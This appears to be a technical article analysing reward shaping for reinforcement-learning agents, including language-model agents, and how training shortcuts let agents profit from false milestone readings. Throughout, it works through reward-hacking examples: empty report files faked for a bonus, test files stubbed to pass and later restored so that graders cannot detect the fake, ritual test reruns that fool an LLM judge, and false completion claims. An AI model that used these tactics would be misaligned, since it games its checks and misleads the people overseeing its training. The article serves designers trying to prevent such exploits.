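The proposition shows only that such a task exists. Yi and Song gave no bonuses and trained the controller on task results alone. It still learned to check in 113 of 1,080 test episodes across six domains, up from 1 before training. Forcing the agent to check before every submission changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.3 percentage points across eight settings. On an adapted customer-service benchmark, the learned controller improved accuracy by 18.2 points although it checked in only 17.2 per cent of attempts. A bonus for checking would thus have rewarded an action that did little good when the agent used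 it indiscriminately.

### Faking first, then working

If the agent has time for both, it can create the empty file on step 1, collect 0.5 and then work on the real report. Its expected return is 0.5 + p, compared with p + 0.5q for honest work alone. If creating the fake file doesn't reduce the agent's other rewards, starting with it is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever honest work might fail to produce a file. With γ below 1, the agent also gains by collecting the bonus earlier.

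All policies that begin with the fake receive the same 0.5, so only the task reward determines which of them is best. The agent still has an incentive to produce a correct report, but the bonus no longer helps it learn how. The agent receives no further bonus for saving its first genuine report, and once every attempt in a GRPO group starts with the fake, the 0.5 disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean. That leaves only the sparse task reward that the bonus was supposed to improve.

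A fake that uses up time may also reduce the chance of success. Let c be this reduction, and suppose again that failed honest attempts save no file. The agent gains by faking first if

c < 0.5(1 − p)

For an agent that would otherwise succeed 80 per cent of the time, the bonus makes up for a drop of up to 10 percentage points in its success rate. At p = 1/3, the same threshold as before, the limit is also 1/3, so the agent would lose nothing by giving up on the task completely.

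### When undoing the fake pays

Under a first-achievement bonus, the agent can undo a fake without losing the bonus, but it needs a reason to do so. One reason is that the fake would fail the final grading.

Suppose a coding agent receives 0.5 when the project's tests first pass. It replaces the tests with stubs that report success without testing anything, runs them and collects the bonus. The final grader gives 0 to any attempt that leaves the tests altered. If the agent leaves the stubs in place, its return is 0.5. If it restores the original tests and then repairs the program with probability p, its expected return is 0.5 + p. Training would therefore reinforce restoring the tests as well as replacing them. With potential-based shaping, the agent would lose 0.5 when it restored the tests, because the check would fail again.

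The restored tests are identical to the originals, so inspecting the final files can't distinguish this attempt from an honest one. The placeholder files that Ivison and colleagues found, by contrast, were still on the disk at the end. To find a fake that the agent has undone, the designer has to read the record of the agent's actions or save copies of the files during the episode.

### The bonus as a potential with memory

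The difference between a bonus and potential-based shaping is smaller than it appears. Let c(s) be 1 if the check passes in state s and 0 otherwise. The flag after step t is then

m_t = max(m_(t−1), c(s_t))

The flag m_t rises to 1 when the check first passes and never falls. The bonus on step t is b(m_t − m_(t−1)), which is b on the step when the flag rises and 0 on all others.

Now count the flag as part of the state, so that the full state is the pair (s, m), and define the potential

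Φ(s, m) = b × m

With γ = 1, the bonus on each step is exactly the change in this potential. The changes telescope to b × m_T because the flag starts at 0. A first-achievement bonus is therefore potential-based shaping over the state and the flag, with the terminal potential kept.

Intermediate values cancel in the sum here, as they do with any other potential, but the type of error is different. The table traces the fake-and-undo run.

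| Steps | Report file | Potential from the state alone | Its error | Flag | Potential from the flag | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | Empty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 to 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The check is wrong only at steps 3 and 4, but the flag stays wrong until the end.

Unlike a single false positive, which is permanent, a temporary false negative does little harm. If the check misses a correct report on one step and finds it on the next, the flag is still set and the agent gets the bonus one step late.

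With γ below 1, the bonus is no longer potential-based. The shaping reward for the flag would be γbm_t − bm_(t−1), which is lower than the bonus by (1 − γ)b on every step that ends with the flag at 1. With γ = 0.99, the fake-and-undo run earns 0.490 from the plain bonus and 0.452 from the shaping reward. If the task never ended, the agent would gradually lose all of the 0.452 through these deductions but would keep the 0.490. The infinite-horizon case of the 1999 theorem therefore covers a potential that includes the flag, but not the plain bonus.

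### Potentials that depend on history

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version of the potential with memory. They replace the current state with the history h, the list of all states visited so far, and define the shaping reward as

F(h_t, h_(t+1)) = γΦ(h_(t+1)) − Φ(h_t)

In the proof, the sum telescopes as before, leaving the original return minus the potential of the history so far. That history is already fixed when the agent chooses its next action, so the optimal policy stays the same.

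Their own method sets the potential to a constant η times the number of subgoals achieved. With one subgoal, η = 0.5 and γ = 1, this is the bonus in the sales example. Müller and colleagues' potential also depends on history, because it counts the highest plan step reached so far.

The proof covers infinitely many steps, so the discounted final potential goes to zero when γ is below 1. But Okudo and Yamada's published algorithm stops when the episode terminates, and it computes the potential on the last step as on any other. An episode of T steps therefore keeps a bonus of γ^T × η × (number of subgoals achieved), including any subgoals the agent faked.

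Their experiments could hardly have revealed this problem, because a subgoal in their method is a state, such as being in a doorway, and the agent can't fake having reached it. They collected subgoals from human participants for three tasks: moving between four rooms, steering a ball in a pinball game and picking up objects with a robot. Their method learned faster than every other method in the comparison.

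They also considered an alternative that gave a high potential only to the subgoal states, but it did not work well. The agent gains reward when it reaches a subgoal and loses it when it moves towards the next one. Counting the subgoals reached over the history avoids this loss.

### Reward machines and false labels

A reward machine, a finite-state machine that changes state as events occur, is a more flexible way to record milestones. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) describes reward machines as representing reward functions that depend on past events as well as the current state. A labelling function detects which events have occurred in the environment, and the machine outputs the reward attached to the resulting change of state. If the learning algorithm treats the machine's state as part of the environment's state, the reward again depends only on the present,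 and standard methods apply.

The sales bonus needs a machine with two states, "no report yet" and "report made". The label "report file exists" moves the machine from the first state to the second, and the agent receives a reward of 0.5 for that transition. No label moves the machine back. A larger machine could require the agent to load the data, compute the totals and save the report, in that order.

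The effect of a false label depends on how the program tracks the machine's state. In the simplest method described in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), the program feeds each label into the machine as if it were certainly correct. Each new machine state depends on the old one, so a single error carries over to all later estimates. If a check gives a false positive on 1 per cent of steps, independently, a machine that can't move back has about a 10 per cent chance of being wrong after 10 steps and 63 per cent after 100. Checking only the final state would give a wrong result 1 per cent of the time.

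*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes an agent that has to mine gold and bring it to a depot. If the agent mistakes another mineral for gold, it may go to the depot too early and fail the task. The paper suggests that a robust agent might dig in many places first, so that it probably has some gold. This error is in the agent's own estimate, and the reward depends on whether it really has gold, so the agent benefits from correcting the error. When the training program makes the error in computing the reward, the agent gains reward from it.

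*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* presents PROB-IRM, a method that learns the structure of a reward machine from unreliable labels. The method learns a new machine when the current one fails to recognise the noisy label sequences the agent encounters. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) includes a reward defined over beliefs about the machine's state, meaning the probabilities that the machine is in each state.

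Using a probability in the potential could help with fakes because, unlike a flag, a probability can fall. Suppose the potential is 0.5 times the probability that the agent has made a real report. If the program detects a new file and assigns a 60 per cent probability that it is a report, the potential rises to 0.3. If the program later opens the file, finds it empty and lowers the probability to 0, the agent loses the 0.3 again, so the error is transient.

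Sensor noise and cheating produce different patterns of error. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* attributes noisy labels to environmental conditions and the limits of sensors, which don't depend on what would benefit the agent. An agent that learns to fool a check produces errors where they increase its reward. A check that is right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary files may be wrong every time on the files this agent creates, and a probability based on ordinary files would then be far too high.

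### Milestones that leave no trace

A potential that depends only on the current state has no memory to make temporary fakes permanent, but it also takes back the reward for real milestones that are temporary. Suppose an agent that can carry one object has to pick up a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box from the next room. If holding the key has a potential of 0.5, the agent gains 0.5 when it picks up the key and loses 0.5 when it puts the key down, although both actions are correct.

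This doesn't change the optimal policy if the terminal potential is zero. But an algorithm that learns from individual steps receives a penalty for a necessary action and may take longer to learn it. If the designer keeps a nonzero terminal potential to reward partial progress, an agent that used the key and then failed to reach the box ends with the same potential as one that never found the key.

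A milestone often has an effect that outlasts it. Here the door stays unlocked, so the designer needs no flag and can set the potential to 0.5 if the agent holds the key or the door is unlocked. But an agent that reads a contract before summarising it leaves the contract unchanged, and one that runs the tests before submitting may leave no new file. A potential can reward these steps after they happen only if it depends on some record of the past.

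### Taking the bonus back

A designer who keeps the flag can still take the bonus back in one of three ways. The program can revoke the bonus whenever the check stops passing. It can run the check again at the end of the episode and deduct the bonus if the check fails. Or it can set the flag's potential to zero at the end, which deducts every bonus whether or not the check passes. The table shows how much of a 0.5 bonus each run keeps with γ = 1. In the last row, the check tests whether the agent is holding the key, and the agent has used the key and put it down.

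| Run | Never taken back | Revoked when the check fails again | Rechecked at the end, same check | Rechecked at the end, error-free check | Flag's potential zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fake-and-undo | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake-and-leave | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key used and put down | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

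Revoking the bonus undoes the effect of the flag. If the agent can also earn the bonus again when the check next passes, then at γ = 1 this is ordinary shaping based on the current state, with the terminal potential kept. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.5 and later subtracting 0.5 would leave the fake-and-undo run with a gain of 0.0098, and the agent could repeat the cycle to gain more. The shaping formula prevents this by making small deductions while the potential is positive.

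Rechecking at the end with the same check gives the same totals, but the agent loses the bonus on the last step instead of the step on which it deletes the file. This makes no difference to an algorithm that scores whole attempts, but one that learns from individual steps must link the loss to the earlier action that caused it. As with the bonuses for exploration, the program must also scale up the deduction if γ is below 1. The advantage is that the designer can use a more thorough check, which may be too slow to run after every action but practical once per episode. In the sales example, opening the file at the end would remove the reward for the fake-and-leave run as well.

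Neither method can preserve the reward for using the key, since the agent no longer holds the key. The final check would have to test for something else, such as the unlocked door. If the milestone leaves no trace, the designer can apply a stricter check when the agent first claims the bonus. The program needs to run this check only when the quick one passes and the flag is still 0.

Zeroing the flag's potential is the only method that leaves every run in the table with the same total. It needs no second check, and it is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy for any γ if the program uses the discounted shaping reward instead of the plain bonus. The agent still receives 0.5 for picking up the key and no penalty for putting it down, so an algorithm that learns from individual steps can still benefit. The bonus would have no effect under GRPO with one reward per attempt.

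### Ritual reruns of tests

A stricter check is difficult to write when the milestone is a way of working. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Lean4AgenticRL* when training language-model agents to repair software. A language model divides each attempt into stages, such as reproducing the fault and verifying the repair. A stage receives +1 if its required conditions hold when the agent leaves it, and −1 otherwise. Code tests some conditions, and a language model judges the rest from the record of the agent's actions.

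One condition requires the agent to try a repair, test it and try again. The final files don't show whether it did, so the judge has to rely on the record of its actions. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times without changing anything between runs.

As a guard, Wang, Friedland and colleagues added penalties for individual steps, based on six rules that a program can check:

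- running the same command three times in a row
- commands that do nothing, such as a pause
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps before the last one that take no action
- repeating a command within a stage without having changed anything in the environment

The guard never pays a positive reward, so the agent can't profit by satisfying it.

They tested the guard by training a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without it. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software faults, the model solved 44.0 per cent before training, 49.4 per cent after training without the guard and 56.0 per cent after training with it. The model trained without the guard repeated commands 66.8 per cent more often than before training. It also made 18.7 per cent more tool calls than the model trained with the guard, which showed almost no such repetition.

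The published formula makes the penalty much smaller in failed attempts than in successful ones. It starts with +1 for an attempt that passes and −1 for one that fails, then adds or subtracts a stage reward of 0.5 in a passing attempt or 0.2 in a failing one. A penalty caps the step's reward at −1.

| Attempt and stage | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, stage conditions met | 1.5 | −1 |
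| Passes, stage conditions not met | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails, stage conditions met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails, stage conditions not met | −1.2 | −1.2 |

No failed attempt can earn more than a successful one through stage rewards alone. But when every attempt in a group fails, an agent that fools the judge with repeated tests gets −1 on the penalised steps, more than the −1.2 it would get for an honest stage that didn't meet the conditions. The formula applies stage rewards and penalties only in groups where no attempt passes or at least 75 per cent do, so most of the pressure against rituals has to come from the groups with many successes.

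The rules also cover only known patterns. An agent could avoid the last rule by making a trivial edit between two test runs, and the judge would have to notice that the edit was pointless. Wang, Friedland and colleagues had another language model review 5,912 stage rewards from training, and it disagreed with 4.84 per cent of them, most commonly because the judge had seen only part of a long record. That rate is an average over the attempts the agents made, so the judge could be wrong more often about an agent that had learned to exploit it.

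## Training choices that stop transient errors from cancelling

A false reading that disappears before the end of an episode adds no net reward if the program follows the shaping formula exactly. The gain when the potential rises and the loss when it falls must have equal weight, and both must count towards the action that caused the rise. Several shortcuts in training code break one of these conditions. The program can then reward a transient error even if it sets the terminal potential to zero.

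### Plain differences in a discounted return

The factor γ inside the shaping reward is easy to leave out. Suppose the program pays the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) on each step, while the algorithm still discounts the return. The potential of an intermediate state s_t then enters the return with weight γ^(t−1) when the agent arrives and −γ^t when it leaves. The shaping rewards add up to

γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t)

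where the sum runs over the intermediate states, t = 1 to T − 1. The last term is absent under exact shaping. It amounts to a small extra reward, (1 − γ)Φ(s_t), for every step the agent spends at a positive potential.

For example, an agent creates an empty report file on step 1, keeps it for 50 states and deletes it on step 51. With γ = 0.99, it gains 0.5 at full weight and loses 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.302, for a net gain of about 0.198.

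The opposite mistake is to leave γ in the shaping reward when the algorithm sums rewards without discounting. The leftover term is then −(1 − γ) Σ Φ(s_t), so the agent loses reward on every step it spends at a positive potential. The table shows the total shaping reward from a fake worth 0.5 under each mistake if the agent creates it on step 1 and later deletes it.

| States with the fake in place | Plain differences, return discounted at 0.99 | Plain differences, return discounted at 0.9 | Shaping with γ = 0.99, return undiscounted | Shaping with γ = 0.9, return undiscounted |
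|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.095 | −0.010 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.326 | −0.050 | −0.50 |
| 50 | 0.198 | 0.497 | −0.250 | −2.50 |

The gain from plain differences cannot exceed 0.5 for one fake, because the agent can at best postpone the loss until discounting makes it negligible. The penalty under the opposite mistake has no such limit. It also applies to honest work, so an agent with a finished report would get more reward by waiting until the last step to save it.

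A negative potential turns the penalty at each step into a bonus. Suppose an agent starts 40 moves from a goal, the potential is minus the distance, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The program uses γ = 0.99 in the shaping reward, adds rewards without discounting and sets the terminal potential to zero. An agent that walks straight to the goal receives 47.8 from shaping and 1 from the task, while one that stands still for all 100 steps receives 79.6 from shaping.

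Plain differences can also teach an agent to stall. Suppose it holds a fake whose potential is 0.5, the terminal potential is zero, and it would pass with probability 0.2 if it submitted now. Submitting gives an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Waiting one step first gives 0.99 × −0.3 = −0.297, which is slightly better, and the same is true at the next step. Under exact shaping, the extra step would add a reward of −0.005, bringing the total for waiting to −0.302, so the agent would do better to submit at once.

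The remedy is to use the same discount factor in both places. Plain differences are correct for an undiscounted return, such as Tev's.

### A web agent trained with plain differences

MiRA, a recent method from Google DeepMind for training web agents, has this mismatch in its published formulas. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and reports tests of it on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop and a code repository.

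A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first divides each task into milestones, usually four. For a question about the total on an invoice, these are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and find the amount. The same model then judges which milestones an agent has reached at each step. A separate network, the potential critic, learns from these judgements to give every state a score P(s) between 0 and 1. The reward on each step is

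r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

with α = 0.3, and the return discounts these rewards with γ = 0.9. Wang, Gooding and colleagues give the standard formula, including γ, in their background section, but describe their own method as a pragmatic variant that doesn't meet the classical conditions.

With these settings, a false rise of 0.5 in P that appears on step 1, lasts for ten states and then vanishes adds about 0.098 to the return. With γ = 0.9, a task reward of 1 on step 15 adds 0.229, so the transient error is worth more than two fifths as much as a success on that step.

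Errors are also less likely to cancel because the potential's input includes the agent's past actions as well as the current page. If an agent fills in a form and then clears it, the page returns to its earlier state, but the record of filling it in remains. P might not fall back to its earlier value, so the false reading may persist, as it does with a first-achievement flag.

The critic also learns only from successful runs, so its training data contains no runs that looked promising and then failed. Its training labels rise in a straight line from one milestone to the next and reach 1 at the end of the run. Within each run in the initial training data, which excluded runs of 15 steps or more, a longer history therefore has a higher label. The critic could learn to give an agent credit merely for having taken more steps.

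The milestones are informative but imperfect. In a validation set, about 21 per cent of the runs that completed every milestone still failed the task, and about 40 per cent of the successful runs skipped at least one milestone. Since the published algorithm computes the shaping reward the same way on every step, an agent that reaches every milestone but fails the task can keep most of the potential.

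MiRA still raised the success rate of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent. Most of the increase came from imitating demonstrations, which alone brought the model to 30.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning without the potential critic reached about 35 per cent, so the shaping accounts for roughly 8 of the 37 percentage points gained.

A separate test varied α on validation tasks:

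| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

Wang, Gooding and colleagues attribute the decline at high values of α to agents overfitting to milestone progress at the expense of the task. The leftover from the discount mismatch grows in proportion to α, which fits this explanation. But the final potential and any errors in the critic also grow with α, and the test doesn't separate these effects. The paper reports no case in which an agent exploited the discount leftover.

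### Dropping the negative changes

An agent sometimes has to destroy work to make progress, for example by deleting a bad draft. A designer who doesn't want to punish this may clip negative changes to zero, as in the bonus that sent Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid agents round in loops. Without discounting, the shaping rewards then add up to

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + D

where D is the total of all the falls in potential during the episode. The agent gets back everything it should have lost. Each time the sales agent creates an empty file and deletes it, D grows by 0.5. An episode of 100 steps has room for 50 such cycles, which earn 25 without discounting and about 16 with γ = 0.99. An honest report earns at most 1.5.

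Clipping also undoes the effect of zeroing the terminal potential. The last shaping reward should be −0.5, but the program raises it to 0, so the fake-and-leave run keeps its 0.5.

With the exact formula, this protection is unnecessary for honest rewriting. If deleting a draft lowers the potential by 0.5, writing the new one raises it by 0.5, and the total doesn't change.

Many training programs limit every reward to a fixed range to keep updates stable. Even if the limit is the same for gains and losses, it can stop errors from cancelling, because an agent may be able to spread its gains over several steps and take its losses in one. Suppose the potential rises by 0.25 for each of four chapter files, and the program limits shaping rewards to between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that creates four empty files gains 1 in total. If it then deletes the whole folder with a single command, the potential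 falls by 1 but the agent loses only 0.5, so it gains a net 0.5 each time it repeats these five steps.

A designer can avoid this by choosing a potential that can never change by more than the limit in one step. The drop to zero at the end counts as a change, so with a limit of 0.5 the potential must never exceed 0.5.

### Two readings of the same state

A program that scores both states at every step, instead of reusing the previous score, scores each intermediate state twice, as the "after" of one step and the "before" of the next. The two scores will match if the check is a fixed script reading an unchanged file. They can differ if the check is a language model, or if a web page is still loading when the script first reads it.

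Let a_t be the reading of state s_t as an "after" and b_t its reading as a "before". The leftover in the return is

Σ γ^t (a_t − b_t)

over the intermediate states. Suppose the check scores an empty report file 0.5 immediately after the agent's action but correctly scores it 0 a moment later. With γ = 1 and zeroing, the fake-and-leave run gains 0.5 on step 3, when the file appears. On each of steps 4 to 9, the "before" reading is 0 and the "after" reading is 0.5, so the agent gains another 0.5 for leaving the file alone. It earns 3.5 by step 9 and loses nothing on step 10. An error that lasted for the whole episode but gave the same reading each time would have earned 0.

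The order of two states in a model's input could produce a similar bias. Müller and Kudenko's vision-language model often favoured the second of two images, but their method doesn't use its answers directly as rewards. If a program instead used such a model to score "before" and "after" together on every step, a preference of 0.05 for the later image would add about 5 to the return of a 100-step episode.

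The program can prevent all of this by storing the reading it takes after each action and reusing it as the "before" reading for the next step.

### Random errors and errors the agent can steer

Some disagreements between readings give the agent nothing to exploit. Suppose each reading contains an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, and the agent's actions don't affect the error's distribution. The expected difference between a_t and b_t is then zero, so no policy gains from the errors on average.

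The errors still make learning harder. If the program takes two fresh readings per step and γ = 1, the error in the total shaping reward over 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is more than the whole task reward. If the program instead reads each state once and stores the result, the intermediate errors cancel. With a zero terminal potential, only the error in the starting reading remains, and its standard deviation is 0.1.

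Clipping makes even this harmless noise add reward. If the true potential never changes, the difference between successive readings is positive half the time and negative half the time. Replacing the negative differences with zero leaves an average reward of about 0.056 per step, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. An agent that does nothing therefore receives about 5.6 over 100 steps, and more in a longer episode.

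An agent could also exploit random errors by choosing when to stop. If the agent can see the check's readings and the designer keeps the terminal potential, the agent can wait for a reading that happens to be high and submit then. Setting the terminal potential to zero removes this option.

A disagreement between two scores of the same state is more serious when it depends on the agent's behaviour. Suppose a language model scores progress from the screen and the agent's latest message, and the program doesn't store the scores. After each action, a message such as "The report is now complete" raises the score by 0.1. When the program scores the same state again as the starting point for the next action, it omits the message, and the score drops back. An agent that makes this claim on every turn gains almost 10 in reward over 100 turns.

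Averaging several readings would reduce random errors but not this bias. Storing the readings would fix it, even though the judge would be just as easy to fool, because at each step the agent would lose what it gained from its previous message.

### Checks that change during training

Storing the readings also works when the check itself changes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reviews a result that Devlin and Kudenko published in 2012 for potentials that change over time. If Φ_t is the version in use when the agent occupies state s_t, the shaping reward for the next step is

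F = γΦ_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) − Φ_t(s_t)

Each state keeps the score it received when the agent visited it, so the terms cancel as before and leave γ^T Φ_T(s_T) − Φ₀(s₀). The terminal potential must again not depend on the agent's actions, and is normally zero.

Suppose the sales agent has received 0.5 for an empty file, and the designer then replaces the existence check, mid-episode, with one that opens the file. Under the time-indexed formula, the agent loses 0.5 on the next step, whatever it does. The total is correct, although an algorithm that learns from single steps may at first attribute the loss to the action taken on that step. If the program rescored the old state with the new check, both readings would be 0 and the agent would keep the 0.5.

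A coefficient that shrinks during training can cause the same error. If the program multiplies each difference by the current coefficient, and the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5 while an empty file exists, the agent gains 0.5 for creating the file and loses only 0.25 for deleting it. Multiplying each potential by the coefficient in force when the program read it prevents this, as does changing the coefficient only between episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with PIES, which lowers the coefficient by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. The agent then trains on the task reward alone, so even a badly flawed shaping reward no longer affects which policy is best.

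Algorithms that learn from stored experience keep past steps in a replay buffer and may train on a step long after the check has changed, so they must also choose how to handle the old rewards. *A Unified Framework* distinguishes ways of doing this. The table applies them to the fake-and-undo run with γ = 1, when the new check no longer accepts an empty file.

| Treatment of the stored steps | Reward for creating the file | Reward for deleting it | Total |
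|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both old readings | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Recompute both readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recompute only the "after" reading | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Recompute only the "before" reading | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The first two treatments preserve the cancellation, but neither gives the learner a stable target. Keeping the old readings mixes steps scored by different versions of the check, while recomputing them changes the rewards for the same steps each time the check changes. The review found no controlled study comparing these treatments.

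*A Unified Framework* also questions a claim in Müller and Kudenko's paper on vision-language models. Their method periodically retrains the potential and recomputes the rewards in the buffer, and they justify this with Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on time-indexed potentials. According to *A Unified Framework*, their paper doesn't make clear whether the program recomputes both readings. Even if it does, the result is ordinary shaping with the current potential, repeated after each retraining, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. MiRA also keeps training its potential critic, and its published algorithm takes both readings from the critic's current version.

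### Potentials that score actions

A check may score the agent's action instead of the resulting state, such as by giving 0.5 to a command that opens the sales data. If the potential depends on both the state and the action, the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. With a zero terminal potential, the discounted shaping rewards over an episode sum to −Φ(s₀, a₀).

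Unlike −Φ(s₀), this term depends on the agent's choice. It also works against the designer's intention, since an agent that starts by opening the data gets a return 0.5 lower than one that starts with an action scored 0. The same applies later in the episode, because the shaping rewards from any state onwards add up to minus the potential of the action chosen there. As Forbes and colleagues note, the program must correct the learned Q-values for the potential to keep the original policy optimal.

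They also describe a failed attempt to generalise this approach. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting any reward that depends on the current state and action into a changing potential over states and actions. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can alter the optimal policy.

### Credit for single steps

Even when the rewards sum correctly, the learning algorithm may not use the sum. In the simplest case, it updates each action using only the reward from the same step. In the fake-and-undo run, creating the file gives a reward of +0.5 and deleting it gives −0.5, so the algorithm makes creation more likely and deletion less likely, even though the two rewards sum to zero.

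Setting the terminal potential to zero doesn't correct this. If the agent never deletes the file, the deduction of 0.5 comes on the last step, so the algorithm attributes it to the agent's action on that step, and the action that created the fake keeps its full credit.

Crediting each action with all the rewards from its own step onwards, as Tev's method does, solves the problem. Counting rewards over a limited window solves it only for fakes that end within the window. If the algorithm counts five steps of reward and estimates nothing beyond them, a fake that lasts longer than five steps appears to increase the total reward.

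Algorithms with a value estimate can use a single step safely, but only if the estimate includes the shaping. An accurate estimate is then V(s) − Φ(s), where V(s) is the expected task return as before, and the one-step advantage of an action is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the value estimate covers the shaping reward as well as the task reward, the potential cancels, along with any errors in it. But when the estimate covers only the task reward, the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) remains, so each action gets credit for an immediate rise in potential even if the rise doesn't last.

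MiRA uses this second combination for part of its update. Its advantage is a weighted average of two estimates, one based on the next step and one on the discounted rewards for the rest of the run. Both include the shaping reward, but the value critic is trained only to predict whether the run succeeds. Wang, Gooding and colleagues argue that this separation keeps the agent directed at the true task. The separation keeps the potential out of the critic's predictions, but it also prevents the critic from cancelling the potential in the one-step estimate. A false rise of 0.5 adds 0.15 to that estimate for the action that caused it.

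With only the one-step estimate, the success rate fell from 31 per cent to about 25 per cent early in training, then recovered to over 37 per cent. The paper attributes the drop to the value critic, which is inaccurate at first. The experiment doesn't show whether the potential contributed.

### How pooling steps magnifies a small reward

Group normalisation can make the problem much worse if it compares single steps instead of whole attempts. Suppose a group has four ten-step attempts at the sales report, one a fake-and-undo run and the other three idle. All four totals are 0, so comparing totals gives no learning signal. If the algorithm instead pools the 40 step rewards, the pool contains one +0.5, one −0.5 and 38 zeros, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.112. Dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +4.47 for creating the file and −4.47 for deleting it.

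As with whole attempts, a smaller shaping reward would give the same advantages.

Wang's Dark Room study, which Hu and colleagues cited as a warning about Tev's reward, shows what this kind of normalisation can do over a full training run. The agents worked mainly in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. On every step, the agent had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A fixed rule compared the prediction with what the agent then saw and gave a score Φ_t between 0 and 1. The shaping reward was

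0.1 × (Φ_t − Φ_(t−1))

Over an episode, these rewards add up to at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing an ALFWorld task. They can still matter because the program pooled the steps of all four attempts in a group, up to about 200 in total, and normalised the reward on each step separately, without using the episode total in which the terms cancel.

Eleven runs kept this reward throughout training with the usual division by the standard deviation and no countermeasures, and all eleven collapsed. They covered models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and several group sizes. In ALFWorld, the collapsed agents predicted their observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. The two larger models improved before their success rates fell.

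These collapses didn't require a false reading. The rule checked each prediction against the actual observation, but an agent could raise its score by seeking out situations that were easy to predict. The potential also depended on the agent's own predictions, so the 1999 theorem would not have applied even if the sum had been correct. The study is best read as evidence about normalisation, and the same calculation would apply to a check that agents could fool.

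### Within-group variance

Wang's explanation concerns groups in which every attempt fails. The task reward is then the same throughout the group, so the only differences come from the shaping reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. If the shaping reward accounts for most of the spread, its coefficient cancels. Training with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of up to about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1 per cent or less.

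These values are too large to have come from normalising four whole attempts, where the maximum is 1.5. Normalising 200 pooled steps allows values up to about 14, which supports the account of how the program grouped the rewards.

In the decisive test, removing only the division by the standard deviation made the agent perform about as well as one without the shaping reward. The shaping reward could still credit single steps wrongly, but at no more than 0.1 it had little influence beside a task reward of 10. Skipping groups in which every attempt failed helped less, leaving the agent 9.9 percentage points short. Gradually lowering the coefficient did not prevent a collapse. The only schedule that avoided one removed the shaping reward completely while the agent was still improving.

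Wang concludes that the danger depends on how much, and for how long, the shaping reward varies within a group while it dominates the advantages. A signal that soon becomes the same for every step leaves no variation to magnify. The shaping reward can become dominant when every attempt in a group fails, but this can also happen in other ways. In an easier version of WebShop, where the task reward is a score between 0 and 1, the prediction reward suppressed learning from the start.

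Variation alone was not enough to cause collapse, however. After a comparison with random noise of the same variance, Wang added a second condition, that the agent must be able to game the signal. Every collapse met both conditions, but some signals that met both did not cause collapse. This suggests that a check with random errors is less dangerous than one the agent can learn to fool, even if their readings vary equally.

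A training program could monitor the share of the spread that comes from shaping, because it computes the task and shaping rewards separately. Wang recorded only averages from the runs and so could not test this measure directly.

### Using the predictions outside the reward

The study also supplied the same information through an auxiliary loss. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, it trained the model directly on the text of the correct prediction instead of rewarding correct predictions. No shaping reward entered the advantages, so the normalisation could not magnify one.

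With the 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, this did no harm and seemed to help, but not because the predictions were correct. In one comparison, agents trained on correct predictions succeeded 68.6 per cent of the time, while agents trained on shuffled or random text averaged 78.8 per cent. With another random seed, the figures were 57.9 and 67.9 per cent. Wang suggests that the extra training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps the model from changing too far in one direction.

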